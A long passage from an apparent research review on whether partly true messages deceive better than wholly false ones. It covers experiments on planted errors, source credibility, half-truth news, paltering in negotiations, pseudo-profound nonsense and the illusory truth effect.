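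The researchers then asked another 28 students to correct any errors in pencil as they read. The gap narrowed, to 14.1% against 18.5%, and was no longer statistically significant. The story's false claims came with supporting arguments, which might have made them more convincing, so the final experiment removed the arguments and divided 96 students into groups that read, corrected or highlighted.

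| What the students did | Wrong judgments after true claims | Wrong judgments after false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Only read | 9.4% | 19.5% |
| Corrected errors | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Highlighted errors | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Students who only read the story were still harmed when the arguments were removed, but looking for errors removed the harm. It didn't seem to matter whether students wrote in the right answer or just marked the wrong one. Students who corrected errors spent about four and a half minutes longer on the story than those who only read it, but the benefit remained after the researchers accounted for reading time.

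Checking helped only with the errors that students caught. Students told to find mistakes marked a little over half of the false claims in one experiment and about two thirds in the other, even though the text contradicted things they almost certainly knew. In the final experiment, students who corrected errors later misjudged 4% of the false claims they had marked and 27% of the ones they had missed. Marking may not explain all of that difference, because a student who is sure about toothbrushing is more likely both to mark a false claim about it and to answer correctly later. The comparison between whole groups doesn't have this problem, since the researchers assigned students to the groups at random.

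The experiment doesn't show that the story changed what the students believed about the world. They judged single statements within minutes of reading, and a fresh memory of the text could have influenced their answers. Nobody asked whether they trusted dentists less or planned to stop brushing their teeth.

Fazio, Marsh and Dolan (2014), in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, put the same kind of misleading statement into a coherent story and into a plain list of sentences. Readers found the story more engaging but picked up more errors from the list. This counts against the idea that readers remember falsehoods because the text around them is flowing and coherent. The experiment did not compare accurate surroundings with inaccurate ones, so it doesn't count against the idea that accurate sentences make readers more likely to pick up an error.

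### Plausible errors and blatant ones

Hinze, Slaten and colleagues (2014), in *Pilgrims sailing the Titanic*, compared plausible with implausible errors. Readers relied on false information when they found it plausible and much less when they did not. Marsh and Yang, in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, likewise conclude from this work that readers tolerate errors less as the errors become more obvious and further from the truth. They think that accepting a near miss is usually sensible, since everyday speech is full of slips and stopping at each one would derail conversation.

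The setting can also put readers on guard. Rapp and colleagues report that people absorbed fewer errors from stories set in fantastic worlds than from those set in ordinary ones. The planted claims were false in both kinds of story, so the setting made the difference. This is some of the better evidence in these experiments for the propagandists' view. However, an unrealistic setting is not quite the same as an inaccurate text, since readers of fantasy know that they are reading fantasy.

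People also seem to check plausibility without meaning to. Tobias Richter and his colleagues showed people a sentence one word at a time and asked only whether the last word was spelled correctly. People took longer to say "yes" when the sentence was false, though its truth had no bearing on the task. Psychologists call this kind of checking *validation*. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* (Wertgen and Richter, 2020) cites a study in which Moses-type errors disrupted reading even when the reader failed to detect them. Despite the truth bias, then, readers do some checking, but the mismatch in such errors isn't large enough to make them stop.

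Readers often check claims against their opinions. Abendroth and Richter had German participants judge claims about 14 disputed scientific questions. One false claim was that German biomass could already meet the country's entire demand for fuel. Participants made more mistakes on false claims that agreed with their own position. On the spelling task, false claims that went against their beliefs slowed them down, but they were no slower after a false claim that agreed with their beliefs than after a true one. An experiment with 226 people gave the same results after the researchers accounted for what each person knew.

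These findings fit Bittman's rule well, including the part about "generally accepted views". A falsehood that agrees with what a reader already thinks can get past the automatic check as smoothly as a fact, even if no part of it is true. The participants judged isolated claims, so the false ones that matched their views had no accurate sentences around them to make them more believable.

### What a credible speaker can and cannot do

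In the model where accuracy builds trust, a publisher who had been right five times could get a false date accepted. Wertgen and Richter tested how a speaker's expertise affects readers' responses to a claim they know is false. In their short stories, a character with high or low expertise made either a true claim, such as that the Pacific is the largest ocean, or a false one, such as that the Atlantic is.

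Readers found the false claim less plausible when the expert made it than when the non-expert did, and they thought less of the expert too. They also read the expert's false sentence, and the one after it, more slowly. They expected more of the expert, so a plain mistake stood out more.

An experiment by Foy and colleagues, which Wertgen and Richter describe, gave a different result. In it, someone at a party says there are wolves in the yard. Readers read this unlikely claim faster when the speaker was sober than when he was on drugs, and they appeared to believe the sober speaker. The two studies differ in several ways, including that Foy's group varied the speaker's trustworthiness while Wertgen and Richter varied expertise. Perhaps more important, readers can compare a claim about oceans with what they learned at school, but they know nothing about this particular yard. If that is the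 reason, a good reputation helps a deceiver with claims that readers can't check from memory, such as the Ostrey opening date, but may hurt him with claims that they can.

A source's poor reputation protects readers less than one would hope, because people forget where they learned things. Marsh and Yang describe a wartime study in which an American propaganda film affected soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that the soldiers forgot the source sooner than the message.

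### Remembering that a claim was false

A false claim can influence readers even after they have been told it is false. In 1993 Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone gave people crime reports with true statements in black and false ones in red, and had some of them do a second task while reading. These distracted readers recommended longer prison sentences when the false statements made a robbery sound worse, as if they had believed the red text. Gilbert concluded that people believe a statement as they take it in and need a further step to reject it.

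Vorms and colleagues challenged this account in 2022. They argued that people who forget whether a statement was true judge it by how plausible it sounds instead of automatically accepting it. In their experiment, people were better at identifying plausible statements as true than as false, with a weak opposite tendency for implausible statements. However, raw scores don't distinguish people who remembered the label from those who guessed well.

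Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, tried to separate remembering whether a statement is true from guessing. They showed 328 Americans statements about little-known laws and customs, each followed by "true", "false" or a question mark. A pretest had sorted the statements by plausibility. The implausible ones included the true statement that in France you can marry a dead person, and the plausible ones included the false statement that Dubai has more skyscrapers than any other city. After doing 20 sums, participants had to pick out the statements they had seen and recall the labels. The researchers estimated from the pattern of answers how often people remembered a label and how often they guessed, using a statistical model that assumes people guess when they don't remember.

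Participants remembered the "false" label for about 76% of the plausible statements they recognized, but only 62% of the implausible ones. Learning that a likely-sounding statement is false is mildly surprising, and surprise seems to help people remember the label. But when participants had forgotten the label of a statement they recognized, and guessed that it had carried one, they guessed "true" 54% of the time for plausible statements and 29% for implausible ones.

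Multiplying the study's estimates together to combine the two effects implies that participants would wrongly label as true about 10% of the plausible statements that the researchers had marked false, compared with 7% of the implausible ones. This small gap might grow over weeks, as people forget more labels and have to guess more often, but the experiment didn't test this because the delay lasted only as long as it took participants to do 20 sums.

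Researchers disagree about whether readers generally remember plausible or implausible material better. Brockmeyer-Koch and Schimke (2026), in *Explaining away the impossible*, had people read German sentences ending in an unexpected word. Some were odd but possible, such as one about a man who likes cycling to work in the rain. Others made no sense, such as one about a man who writes his thoughts in his bicycle. Readers spent longer on the possible endings and recognized them better afterwards. Haeuser and Kray had earlier found the reverse. Readers in the newer study judged the plausibility of every sentence and knew that absurd ones were coming, so they may have learned to dismiss those quickly.

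Work by Hubbard and Federmeier suggests a way to reconcile some of these results. Their participants recalled whole sentences best when the sentences were predictable, but recalled single words and fragments best when the endings were implausible. Readers can evidently remember a word from an absurd sentence without remembering its message. However, all these studies tested memory for wording, and none measured whether readers believed the sentences.

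### Nine errors in a medical paper

The participants in most of these experiments were students or online volunteers. Scientific journals rely on more demanding readers, the peer reviewers, who are experts that read a paper before publication and advise the editors whether to accept it. The medical journal BMJ tested its own reviewers in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). The researchers took three published papers about randomised trials, removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each. They then sent the papers to the reviewers one at a time over several months.

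Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, found that 607 reviewers noticed an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors planted in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper pointed it out, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study. Other planted-error studies have had similar results, and according to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*, no reviewer in them found every error and some found none.

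Reviewers missed about 70% of the errors, but most still recommended rejection. In the group that received no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper after finding an average of 2.13 major errors, so one or two serious faults were apparently enough. In a simplified model where a reviewer has an independent 29% chance of spotting each error, she would miss a single error 71% of the time but miss all nine only about 5% of the time. This supports the old propagandists' advice to keep errors few. The trial can't confirm it, though, because none of the papers contained just one error, and real errors aren't equally easy to see.

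The conditions were somewhat artificial. Reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers belonged to a study, and about half of those invited declined or were ineligible. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. A few came across the original articles while searching the literature, and either assumed that the work must be sound or realized that someone had tampered with it and looked harder for errors. Evidence from real papers is no more reassuring. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Many such deficiencies are omissions, which may be harder to notice than mistakes because there is nothing on the page to object to.

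The planted errors also differ from the wrong date in the Ostrey leaflet. An expert who reads the methods carefully can see that a trial is badly designed, but a reviewer would have to go back to the records to find a false number that is plausible and agrees with everything around it. Detection rates from the BMJ trial may therefore overestimate how often readers notice false facts in otherwise accurate text.

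Training helped a little. One group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop and another worked through a package at home. On the next paper, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13. About six months after the training, the advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how reviewers had done at the start. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve the detection of errors.

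One effect of the BMJ training did last. On the third paper, 91% of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group, although by then the two groups were finding similar numbers of errors. Perhaps these reviewers, like the students who skipped more questions when money was at stake, had become warier without becoming much better at spotting errors. The trial could not show whether they would also have rejected sound papers more often, because all three of its papers deserved rejection.

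## Experiments comparing partly false messages with wholly false ones

The researchers who planted errors in stories and medical papers tested whether readers would notice them. They seldom varied how much of the surrounding text was true, which is what the propagandists' rule is about. Only a handful of experiments compare partly false messages with wholly false ones. The most direct comparison is the German study of Covid-19 news by Hameleers and his colleagues.

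### Refugees in Mannheim

Hameleers, Humprecht and colleagues (2023), in *Degrees of deception*, surveyed 1,490 people in Germany in July 2020, using quotas to match the population in age, gender and education. Each participant read two articles about the spread of the coronavirus, one concerning migrants and the other runners. Participants were randomly assigned accurate, partly false or fabricated articles.

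The accurate article on migrants came from German news outlets that had checked its claims. It reported that buses of refugees had arrived in Mannheim early in the pandemic, and that strict measures let them keep their distance, which they did. The partly false version kept the buses and the city but said that the refugees could not follow the distancing rules and stood too close together. The fabricated version said they held illegal "corona parties" with loud music and barbecues. On runners, the accurate article said there was no evidence that they were as dangerous as people sometimes assumed. The partly false version said that two metres was not enough distance from a runner, and the fabricated one called runners "extremely dangerous" and said they could easily infect people they passed.

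Participants rated each article from 1 to 7 on seven statements, such as whether it was accurate, honest and trustworthy, and the researchers averaged the answers into a credibility score. Compared with the accurate article on migrants, the partly false version scored 0.53 points lower and the fabricated version 1.55 points lower. For the articles on runners, the drops were 1.05 and 1.78 points. Participants also reported agreeing with the partly false article on migrants about as much as with the accurate one, although the two gave opposite accounts of whether the refugees had kept their distance.

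On both subjects, the half-true article lost less credibility than the invented one, as the propagandists would expect. But the published figures exaggerate the difference for a typical reader. Before showing the articles, the researchers asked participants to rate their attitudes to migrants and to people who exercise in the street, again on a scale from 1 to 7. Their statistical model let the effect of each article depend on those attitudes. In such a model, a figure like the drop of 0.53 applies to a reader whose attitude score is zero, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. The researchers could have shifted the scale so that zero meant an average reader, but the published margins of error suggest that they did not.

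The model's other coefficients make it possible to estimate the change for readers with other attitudes:

| Change in credibility compared with the accurate article | As published (attitude score of 0) | Average reader | Most hostile reader (score of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants, partly false | −0.53 | −0.11 | +0.31 |
| Migrants, fabricated | −1.55 | −0.49 | +0.55 |
| Runners, partly false | −1.05 | −0.50 | +0.35 |
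| Runners, fabricated | −1.78 | −0.85 | +0.60 |

For the average reader, the fabricated articles lost only about 0.35 to 0.4 points more credibility than the partly false ones. Among the readers most hostile to runners, the fabricated story of illegal parties seemed more credible than either of the other versions. These estimates assume that the effect of attitude is linear, and hardly anyone was that hostile to runners. On migrants, however, the fabricated version overtakes the partly false one at an attitude score of about 5.7, and judging by the spread of answers, perhaps a tenth of participants scored higher than that. Staying close to the facts seems to have mattered less to readers who already disliked migrants when the story matched their opinions, which is consistent with Bittman's rule.

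The researchers also acknowledge that the articles differed in more than how much of them was true. A party with barbecues during a lockdown is a wilder story and a nastier accusation than a crowd standing too close together. Most participants also had no way of knowing whether buses had really arrived in Mannheim, so they could hardly have recognized the true part of the partly false article as true. A better test would add an equally mild story about a bus that never existed, to see whether readers found it just as credible.

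The accurate articles scored best, in line with a much larger body of evidence. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined the results of 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by a little over one standard deviation, a large gap. They were also better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. This seems to conflict with the truth bias, but being asked to judge accuracy may itself make people doubt. The false items in these experiments were also ones that fact-checkers had already debunked, and these may be easier to spot than a wrong date in a leaflet.

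### What the fact-checks changed

Hameleers and colleagues tested something close to the complaint of Tennyson's parson that a half-true story is harder to fight. After the first ratings, they showed about half of the participants a fact-check that explained where the false articles were wrong. Participants then rated whether the original article was inaccurate and how much they agreed with four statements, such as that they would keep a greater distance from groups of migrants in future or that Germany should stop taking in refugees during the crisis.

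The fact-checks made both kinds of false article look much less accurate. On migrants, ratings of inaccuracy rose by 2.08 points for the partly false article and 2.77 for the fabricated one, and the results for runners were similar. But the fact-checks lowered agreement with the four statements only among people who had read a fabricated article, by 0.79 points on migrants and 0.68 on runners. People who had read a partly false article accepted that it had misled them, but their agreement barely changed.

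The partly false articles may not have changed anyone's opinion about refugees, in which case the fact-check had nothing to undo. The study can't rule this out because everyone in it read some version of the articles, so there was no baseline for their opinions. The researchers lean toward a different explanation, that half-truths have a lasting effect that corrections can't remove.

### A smaller test in Poland

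Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) did not find the same ranking in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*. They had GPT-4 write three conversations in which someone asks an AI assistant about exercise and mental health, and they gave each of 99 Polish students one to read. One conversation was accurate. Another made plausible-sounding but unsupported claims, for example that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can completely replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The third relied on invented science, such as the claim that electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles realign the pathways of the nervous system.

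On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the credibility of the accurate conversation at 5.30, the plausible pseudoscience at 3.73 and the invented science at 3.36. The difference between the two pseudoscientific conversations was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people judge such claims as either sound or unsound, without grading how unsound they are.

That conclusion is too strong for a study with only 33 students per conversation. The gap of 0.37 points is almost exactly the gap for an average reader in the German study. Given the spread of the ratings, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 points in favour of the invented science to 1.1 points in favour of the plausible version. The Polish result is therefore compatible with both the German result and no difference.

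Students with more intellectual humility, who more readily admitted they might be wrong about health, gave both pseudoscientific conversations lower ratings, but their humility made no difference to how they rated the accurate one. Students' willingness to share a conversation did not differ significantly among the three. If this holds more widely, people might share an absurd text as readily as a sensible one, but a sample of 99 students is too small to establish that.

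### Does a true opening help?

In *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, a group of marketing researchers (Barchetti et al., 2022) took Tennyson's lines as a hypothesis. They wrote short social media posts that joined two statements with the word "therefore". In one post, the opening statement was that sustainable practices may cost businesses money, and the conclusion was that sustainability means putting the environment ahead of people. The researchers classed the opening as true and the conclusion as false, and the conclusion does not follow from the opening.

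To choose the statements, the researchers had 383 students rate 61 claims about sustainability and genetically modified crops. They kept true claims that students recognised as true and false claims that students recognised as false, as long as liberals and conservatives gave similar ratings. They then combined the claims in four ways: true then true, true then false, false then true, and false then false. In the main experiment, 287 people recruited online each read one post about sustainability and rated how truthful and how honest it was.

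People rated posts that opened with a true statement as more truthful than posts that opened with a false one. Whether the conclusion after "therefore" was true made no significant difference. A post with a true opening and a false conclusion scored about as well as one that was true throughout, while a true conclusion did not raise the score of a post with a false opening. If the ratings depended on the share of truth, the two mixed posts should have scored alike, because each was half true. Delmer's formula also opened with "cover".

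The researchers suggest that a true opening makes the writer seem trustworthy and puts readers in an agreeable mood, which carries over to the next claim, but they did not measure trust or mood. A more basic problem is that people rated the whole post and never the false half on its own. Someone who reads "Ostrey Bridge has three arches, therefore it opened in 1898" might give it a middling score because the arches are right, without believing the date. The pretest also removed any falsehood that students found convincing, so the experiment tested claims that most readers could already see were wrong, whereas a deceiver usually wants falsehoods that readers won't notice.

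The other experiment, with 425 people and posts about genetically modified crops, added a test of how readily someone accepts profound-sounding nonsense. Participants rated sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". The half-truth effect appeared only among people with low scores, who were hard to impress with such sentences. People with middling or high scores rated all four kinds of post as about equally true.

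The spot-check model may explain this result. In that model, true statements help a deceiver only if readers check something, and the low scorers in this experiment may be the readers who do. Their judgment of the opening statement influenced how they judged the rest, whereas people who accept grand nonsense gave the writer no extra credit for starting with a fact.

In both experiments, participants then saw their post again with a rebuttal written on it. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues designed this method so that seeing the original message again would bring the rebuttal to mind. When participants later rated the post without the rebuttal, every kind of post in the sustainability experiment seemed less truthful, but posts with true openings still rated above those with false ones. In the other experiment, the rebuttal led the people most easily impressed by nonsense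 to rate posts with true openings as more truthful than posts with false ones, as the people hardest to impress did. People with middling scores instead tended to rate posts that were true throughout above all the others.

### A kernel of familiarity

Daniel McLennan, a psychology student in New Zealand, looked for a related effect and did not find it. In *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims* (2023), he started from the common idea that a familiar "kernel of truth" makes false claims more convincing. For example, someone might read the true claim that the Nile flows northwards, and later the false claim that the Nile is the longest river in Asia. Because "the Nile" is now familiar, the illusory truth effect might spread from those words to the whole sentence.

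In one experiment, 292 people rated how interesting they found 40 trivia claims, spent ten minutes on picture puzzles, and then judged another 40 claims true or false. Ten of these claims were repeats, ten were new, and 20 combined part of an earlier claim with new information. People called the repeated claims true 25 percentage points more often than the new ones. They called the partly repeated claims true no more often than the new ones, and if anything slightly less often.

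After the short delay, people might have remembered the original sentence and noticed the change. McLennan therefore ran the experiment again with 208 people and a gap of nearly three days. Repeated claims still had an advantage, now 15 points, and half-familiar claims still had none. In the last experiment, also with 208 people, some participants judged the half-familiar claims alongside repeated ones and others alongside new ones, but the contrast made no difference.

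McLennan favors the explanation that a claim feels true when its parts are already linked in memory. Reading about the Nile strengthens a person's idea of the Nile but does not link it to Asia. On this account, an officer who has read about the three arches of Ostrey Bridge is no more likely to believe that it opened in 1898.

The results count against a loose version of the propagandists' rule, in which any recognisable detail lends weight to the falsehood beside it. They are weaker evidence against the rule itself, because the familiar part was a fragment of an earlier sentence, which could itself have been false. Participants never saw a false claim in an otherwise accurate text. They also had no reason to think that one author had written all the claims and had been right so far, as readers must for a deceiver to gain their trust through accuracy.

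### Whether the deceiver needs a falsehood

If a text with one falsehood works better than a text with many, a deceiver might not need any. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, using articles written by language models. Each article presented its subject in a positive or negative light. Some used true statements selected from mainstream news reports, others exaggerated, and others made things up. The lies had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than that of the selected facts.

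This suggests that a deceiver who wants to turn the people of Ostrey against their council may gain nothing by lying and would run some risk of being caught. The finding also counts somewhat against the claim that partly false messages beat wholly false ones, because fabricated articles had large effects too. But the study measured opinions, and many different stories can push readers' opinions the same way. An officer who needs one particular date is harder to mislead with selected facts, because the deceiver has to find true statements that point to the wrong year. Other researchers have tested a similar question with AI persuaders restricted to true statements.

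Paltering can plant a specific false belief too, at least in a negotiation. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues recruited 80 students to sell an imaginary piece of land. It was worth up to $44 million for housing but more than $60 million for commercial development, and a higher price earned the student a larger cash bonus. Members of the research team played the buyers, who always intended to develop the land commercially. The students knew only that the buyer ran a company that built housing, and they had instructions to ask about the buyer's plans.

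Some buyers told the truth, some lied and said they would build housing, and others answered that they had only ever developed residential property before, which was true but irrelevant.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the buyer had commercial plans | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated from 1 to 7 after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
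| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The misleading answer worked about as well as the lie, both on what the sellers believed and on the price. The differences were not statistically significant, but with about 27 sellers per group, the experiment might have missed a modest advantage for lying. The setting also favoured the misleading answer, because the sellers already thought of the buyer as a builder of houses and the answer only had to confirm what they expected.

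The palterers had said nothing false, but once the students learned the truth, they thought the palterers were nearly as dishonest as the liars and were just as reluctant to deal with them again. An anonymous author has no reputation to lose in this way, and a fact-checker can't point to a false sentence in a text made entirely of true statements.

People seem to like paltering for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. In another experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Some chose between the truth and an outright lie that gave them an 80% chance of a sale. Others chose between the truth and a misleading but accurate answer that gave them a 60% chance. Only 55% of the first group chose to lie, while 71% of the second chose the misleading answer. Participants also rated the misleading answer as much more ethical.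 Snepp said he avoided outright falsehoods because they are easy to expose, and that may well be right. But practitioners' preference for true material is weak evidence that it deceives people better, because using it also lets them feel more honest.

One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, was later accused of manipulating data in some of her other papers, which she has denied. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper state that she did not collect the data for any of the main experiments, including those with the land and the car. The fourth did not know.

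### Does the truth persuade better?

Two sets of experiments published in 2025 appear to disagree about whether truth has any advantage. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,607 participants. Two experiments tested short messages written to persuade people of a claim, and two tested short messages written to attract attention. The writers were people in two experiments and the language model GPT-3.5 in the others (Setionago, 2026, *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*). Some messages had to draw on information the writer believed to be true, some on information the writer believed to be false, and some had no restriction.

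Other participants rated the messages and found the truthful ones more persuasive. The truthful messages also moved readers further towards the claim, while the false ones often made readers believe it less. Persuasiveness depended mainly on how true a message seemed. Sharing depended more on whether a message stirred positive feelings and helped people connect with others. Readers found messages from writers with no restriction nearly as truthful as those from writers told to be accurate.

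In the experiment by Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, by contrast, viewers believed invented news stories almost as often as real ones, with a gap of four percentage points. The two teams gave the liars very different tasks. Fay's false writers had to support a claim with material they thought untrue, a restriction real deceivers would rarely accept, and readers could compare that material with what they already knew. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's students could make up any news event they liked, and viewers had no way of knowing whether an airport had closed or a film had opened that week.

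Fay and colleagues asked how persuasive a message was and tracked belief in the claim it supported, whereas Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's viewers only guessed whether each story was real. Knowing that half the stories were invented probably made these viewers doubt true ones more than they would have at home.

Together, the two results suggest that truth helps a message mainly when readers know enough to recognise it. Neither team tested partly false messages. In the video experiment, though, wholly invented stories were only four points behind wholly true ones, so a half-invented story would presumably gain less than four points over a wholly invented one.

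People expect the gap to be much wider. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia described three everyday conversations to 1,011 Americans and asked whether the listener would believe the speaker. In one, a person selling a car says no dog has ever ridden in it. About 46% expected the buyer to believe this if it was true, but only 27% if it was a lie, although the words were identical. For a friend who says dinner was good, the figures were 98% and 71%.

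Expecting to be disbelieved can make people less willing to lie. In a further experiment, 276 students chose whether to record a real or an invented story. When a believed lie paid $20 and a believed truth paid $10, 67% chose the truth, even though a lie would have earned them $10.40 on average and the truth $5.60, going by how often viewers had believed the earlier videos. When students received the same sums whether or not anyone believed them, only 18% chose the truth, so dislike of lying can't explain most of the honesty in the first group. Many of those students seem to have passed up the money because they thought a lie would fail.

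The students who recorded both kinds of video had also overrated the truth, and they predicted which of their lies would succeed no better than chance. Delmer, Bittman and Snepp had years of practice, but like the students, they rarely found out which stories people had believed. Their faith in a core of truth may come partly from the same mistake.

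## Experiments on nonsense, repetition and the number of arguments

Nearly all the messages in the experiments so far made sense, and most participants saw each one only once. In other experiments, people admired meaningless sentences, agreed with a message because it contained more arguments, or found a claim more believable because they had seen it before. These results are the best experimental evidence against the propagandists' rule, because they suggest that a deceiver doesn't need accuracy or care.

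### Sentences with no meaning

Some websites generate wise-sounding sentences by randomly combining vague buzzwords in grammatical order. One takes its vocabulary from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the doctor who wrote *Quantum Healing*. A typical sentence is "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which is gibberish in the strict sense, since nobody meant anything by it. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked 279 students to rate how profound ten such sentences were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Only 18% of the students gave an average below 2, and 27% gave one above 3.

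In a later experiment, the researchers showed 114 Americans the random sentences and some of Chopra's vaguer tweets, mixed with other material. The random sentences and tweets averaged 2.72, close to the 3.05 for motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" and well above the 1.44 for plain truths such as "Newborn babies require constant attention."

But the study measured how profound people found the sentences, not whether they believed them. A person can find the sentence about babies shallow and be certain that it is true, or find the sentence about wholeness deep without believing anything new, because it makes no claim that anyone could act on. The instructions also encouraged participants to find meaning by asking them to take a moment to think about what each sentence might mean.

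The people most impressed by the random sentences tended to do worse on vocabulary tests and on reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They also tended to be more religious, to believe more in the paranormal and to trust their intuition more. These correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. Reflective people may seem good at spotting nonsense partly because they are harder to impress. In a smaller experiment, they rated the motivational quotations about as highly as everyone else did, which suggested a specific talent for spotting nonsense. In a larger experiment with 232 people, however, they gave the quotations slightly lower ratings too, and they were not significantly better at telling quotations from nonsense.

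Correct grammar seems to be a large part of why nonsense can pass for meaningful text. Pennycook and colleagues point out that "Unparalleled transforms meaning beauty hidden abstract" is obviously a jumble, whereas the same words in a grammatical order look like an attempt to communicate. Readers who assume the sentence has a meaning but cannot find it may blame their own limits. The researchers quote the philosopher Dan Sperber, who wrote that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". They suggest that reflective readers are more willing to blame the sentence.

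### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his colleagues there were too much in awe of mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. He chose one of the two at random and added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, which presented a mathematical model with an equation. The symbols in the equation did not correspond to anything in either abstract.

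On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the research 4.7 points higher when its abstract included the equation. The gain depended on their training:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson also describes a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which non-experts found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, while neuroscientists did not.

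Eriksson's design resembles the Ostrey leaflet with the wrong date, because he added only one meaningless sentence to each of two abstracts from well-cited papers in good journals. He never tested an abstract made entirely of meaningless sentences. The experiment shows that a little nonsense can make a sound text look better to readers outside the field, but not that nonsense is more convincing than plausible text. A formula for the load on the arches might make the officer trust the leaflet slightly more, though an engineer would probably notice that it made no sense.

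### Nine arguments against three

Readers can also mistake length for quality. Strong cases often come with long, detailed arguments, so people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which people who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb like this agreed more with a message that contained nine arguments than with one that contained three. Counting arguments takes almost no effort, but people usually have to read closely to notice that an argument is weak.

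In Petty and Cacioppo's theory, people can be persuaded by thinking carefully about the arguments or by responding to surrounding cues, such as who is speaking or how much there is to read. Which one happens depends largely on *involvement*, meaning how much the subject matters to the reader personally. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann tested this with a magazine advertisement for a product that only some of the students had a reason to care about. The advertisement gave strong or weak arguments, and the endorsers were sports stars or ordinary citizens. Argument quality had more influence on the students who cared, and the endorser had more influence on those who did not.

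The officer and a passer-by would then read a deceiver's arguments differently. The officer has to sign for the grant, so she is likely to examine the arguments, and weak ones may count against the bridge. A passer-by who glances at a list of nine reasons to save it may be impressed by how many there are. This is an exception to the propagandists' rule, but a deceiver can benefit from it without using false or foolish arguments. Nine true facts about the bridge make a leaflet just as long as nine inventions, and they are safer if somebody checks.

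Later research complicates the theory. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, argue that Petty and Cacioppo's "strong" arguments mixed two qualities, how desirable the promised effects are and how likely they are to happen. Texts that promised more desirable effects were more persuasive. This makes it harder to treat these experiments as evidence about truth, because an argument may appeal to readers by promising something pleasant rather than by showing that it is likely. The abstract of a dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, describes the results on this kind of involvement as "somewhat unstable".

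A more basic objection concerns how the researchers chose their arguments. As *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) explains, Petty and Cacioppo called a message strong if people who were told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe noted that if a strong message failed to persuade careful readers, researchers would not conclude that the theory was wrong. They would presumably decide that the message had not been strong after all. The finding that careful readers respond to strong arguments is therefore close to being true by definition. The finding about the number of arguments is less open to this objection, because researchers can count arguments without measuring how readers react to them.

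### What repetition does

Psychologists usually measure the illusory truth effect in two stages. Participants first see a set of statements and do something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. After a few minutes, days or weeks, they judge the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones. The effect is the difference between the truth ratings of old and new statements. Researchers vary which statements appear in the first stage, so that the same statement is old for some participants and new for others.

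*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of published studies reported a significant effect, which suggests that some studies without one were never published. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated that repetition raises perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, a small but dependable effect. The effect was 0.41 for ordinary statements, such as trivia, and 0.17 for news headlines. Repetition raised the perceived truth of true and false statements by similar amounts.

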